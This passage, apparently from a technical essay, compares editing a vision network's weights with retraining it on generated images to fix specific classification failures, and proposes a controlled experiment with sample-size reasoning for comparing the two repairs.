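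A generator may be most useful for testing a repair. ImageNet has only 50 test photographs per class, too few to show what an edit does to flies on flowers. A generator can produce more pictures of flies on flowers to test generalisation. To test locality, it can produce the pictures most at risk from the edit, such as bees on flowers, flies on leaves and daisies without insects. At the failure rate of 4.11%, about 2,400 pictures of flies on flowers would contain 100 failures to test the repair on.

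Generated tests can serve for more than one network. Yang and colleagues built their benchmark from the mistakes of one vision transformer, then kept only the pictures that a smaller one also got wrong. All of the synthetic pictures remained, compared with 65% of the photographs. However, pictures that every network gets wrong may also be ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so people need to check the tests. If the exemplar and the tests come from the same generator, an edit could score well by responding to traces that the generator leaves in its pictures. Using a second generator or real photographs for the final test is safer.

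An engineer could also combine the two kinds of repair by editing the network as soon as a user reports a serious mistake, then adding pictures like the misclassified one to the next scheduled training run. The new network would start without the edit, so side effects from edits wouldn't accumulate.

### An experiment that would compare them

None of the studies compared here used both generated training pictures and editing to repair the same failures. Santurkar and colleagues used the same altered pictures for editing and fine-tuning, but the pictures all came from one class, which put fine-tuning at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues compared editing, fine-tuning and full retraining on the same errors, but they didn't use generated pictures or test other pictures with the same fault.

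A fair experiment could start from the 30 failing topics that Gao and colleagues found with AdaVision. Each topic has 50 new photographs from the web for testing, and their network got about 410 of the 1,500 wrong. That is enough to compare two repairs, since distinguishing a method that fixes 60% of errors from one that fixes 80% takes only about 80 errors per method.

Every method would get the same description of the fault and the same generated pictures, checked by people. One copy of the network would train on these pictures together with the original photographs, and a second would retrain only its head. A third would have its weights edited using a few of the pictures. A fourth would train for as long on the original photographs alone, to show how much of the improvement is due to further training or chance.

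Interpolation can vary the strength of each repair, so researchers could compare the methods at the same loss of ordinary accuracy, such as 0.25 percentage points. ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs are enough to measure a loss that small, which amounts to 125 photographs. If a repair changed 500 classifications from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the standard error of the net change would be about 22 photographs. Researchers should also report the two kinds of change separately and test the classes most at risk.

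They would then repeat the comparison with one, five and all 30 topics. I expect editing to do best on a single urgent fault and retraining to catch up as the number of faults grows, but only such a test can show whether retraining overtakes editing, and at how many faults.
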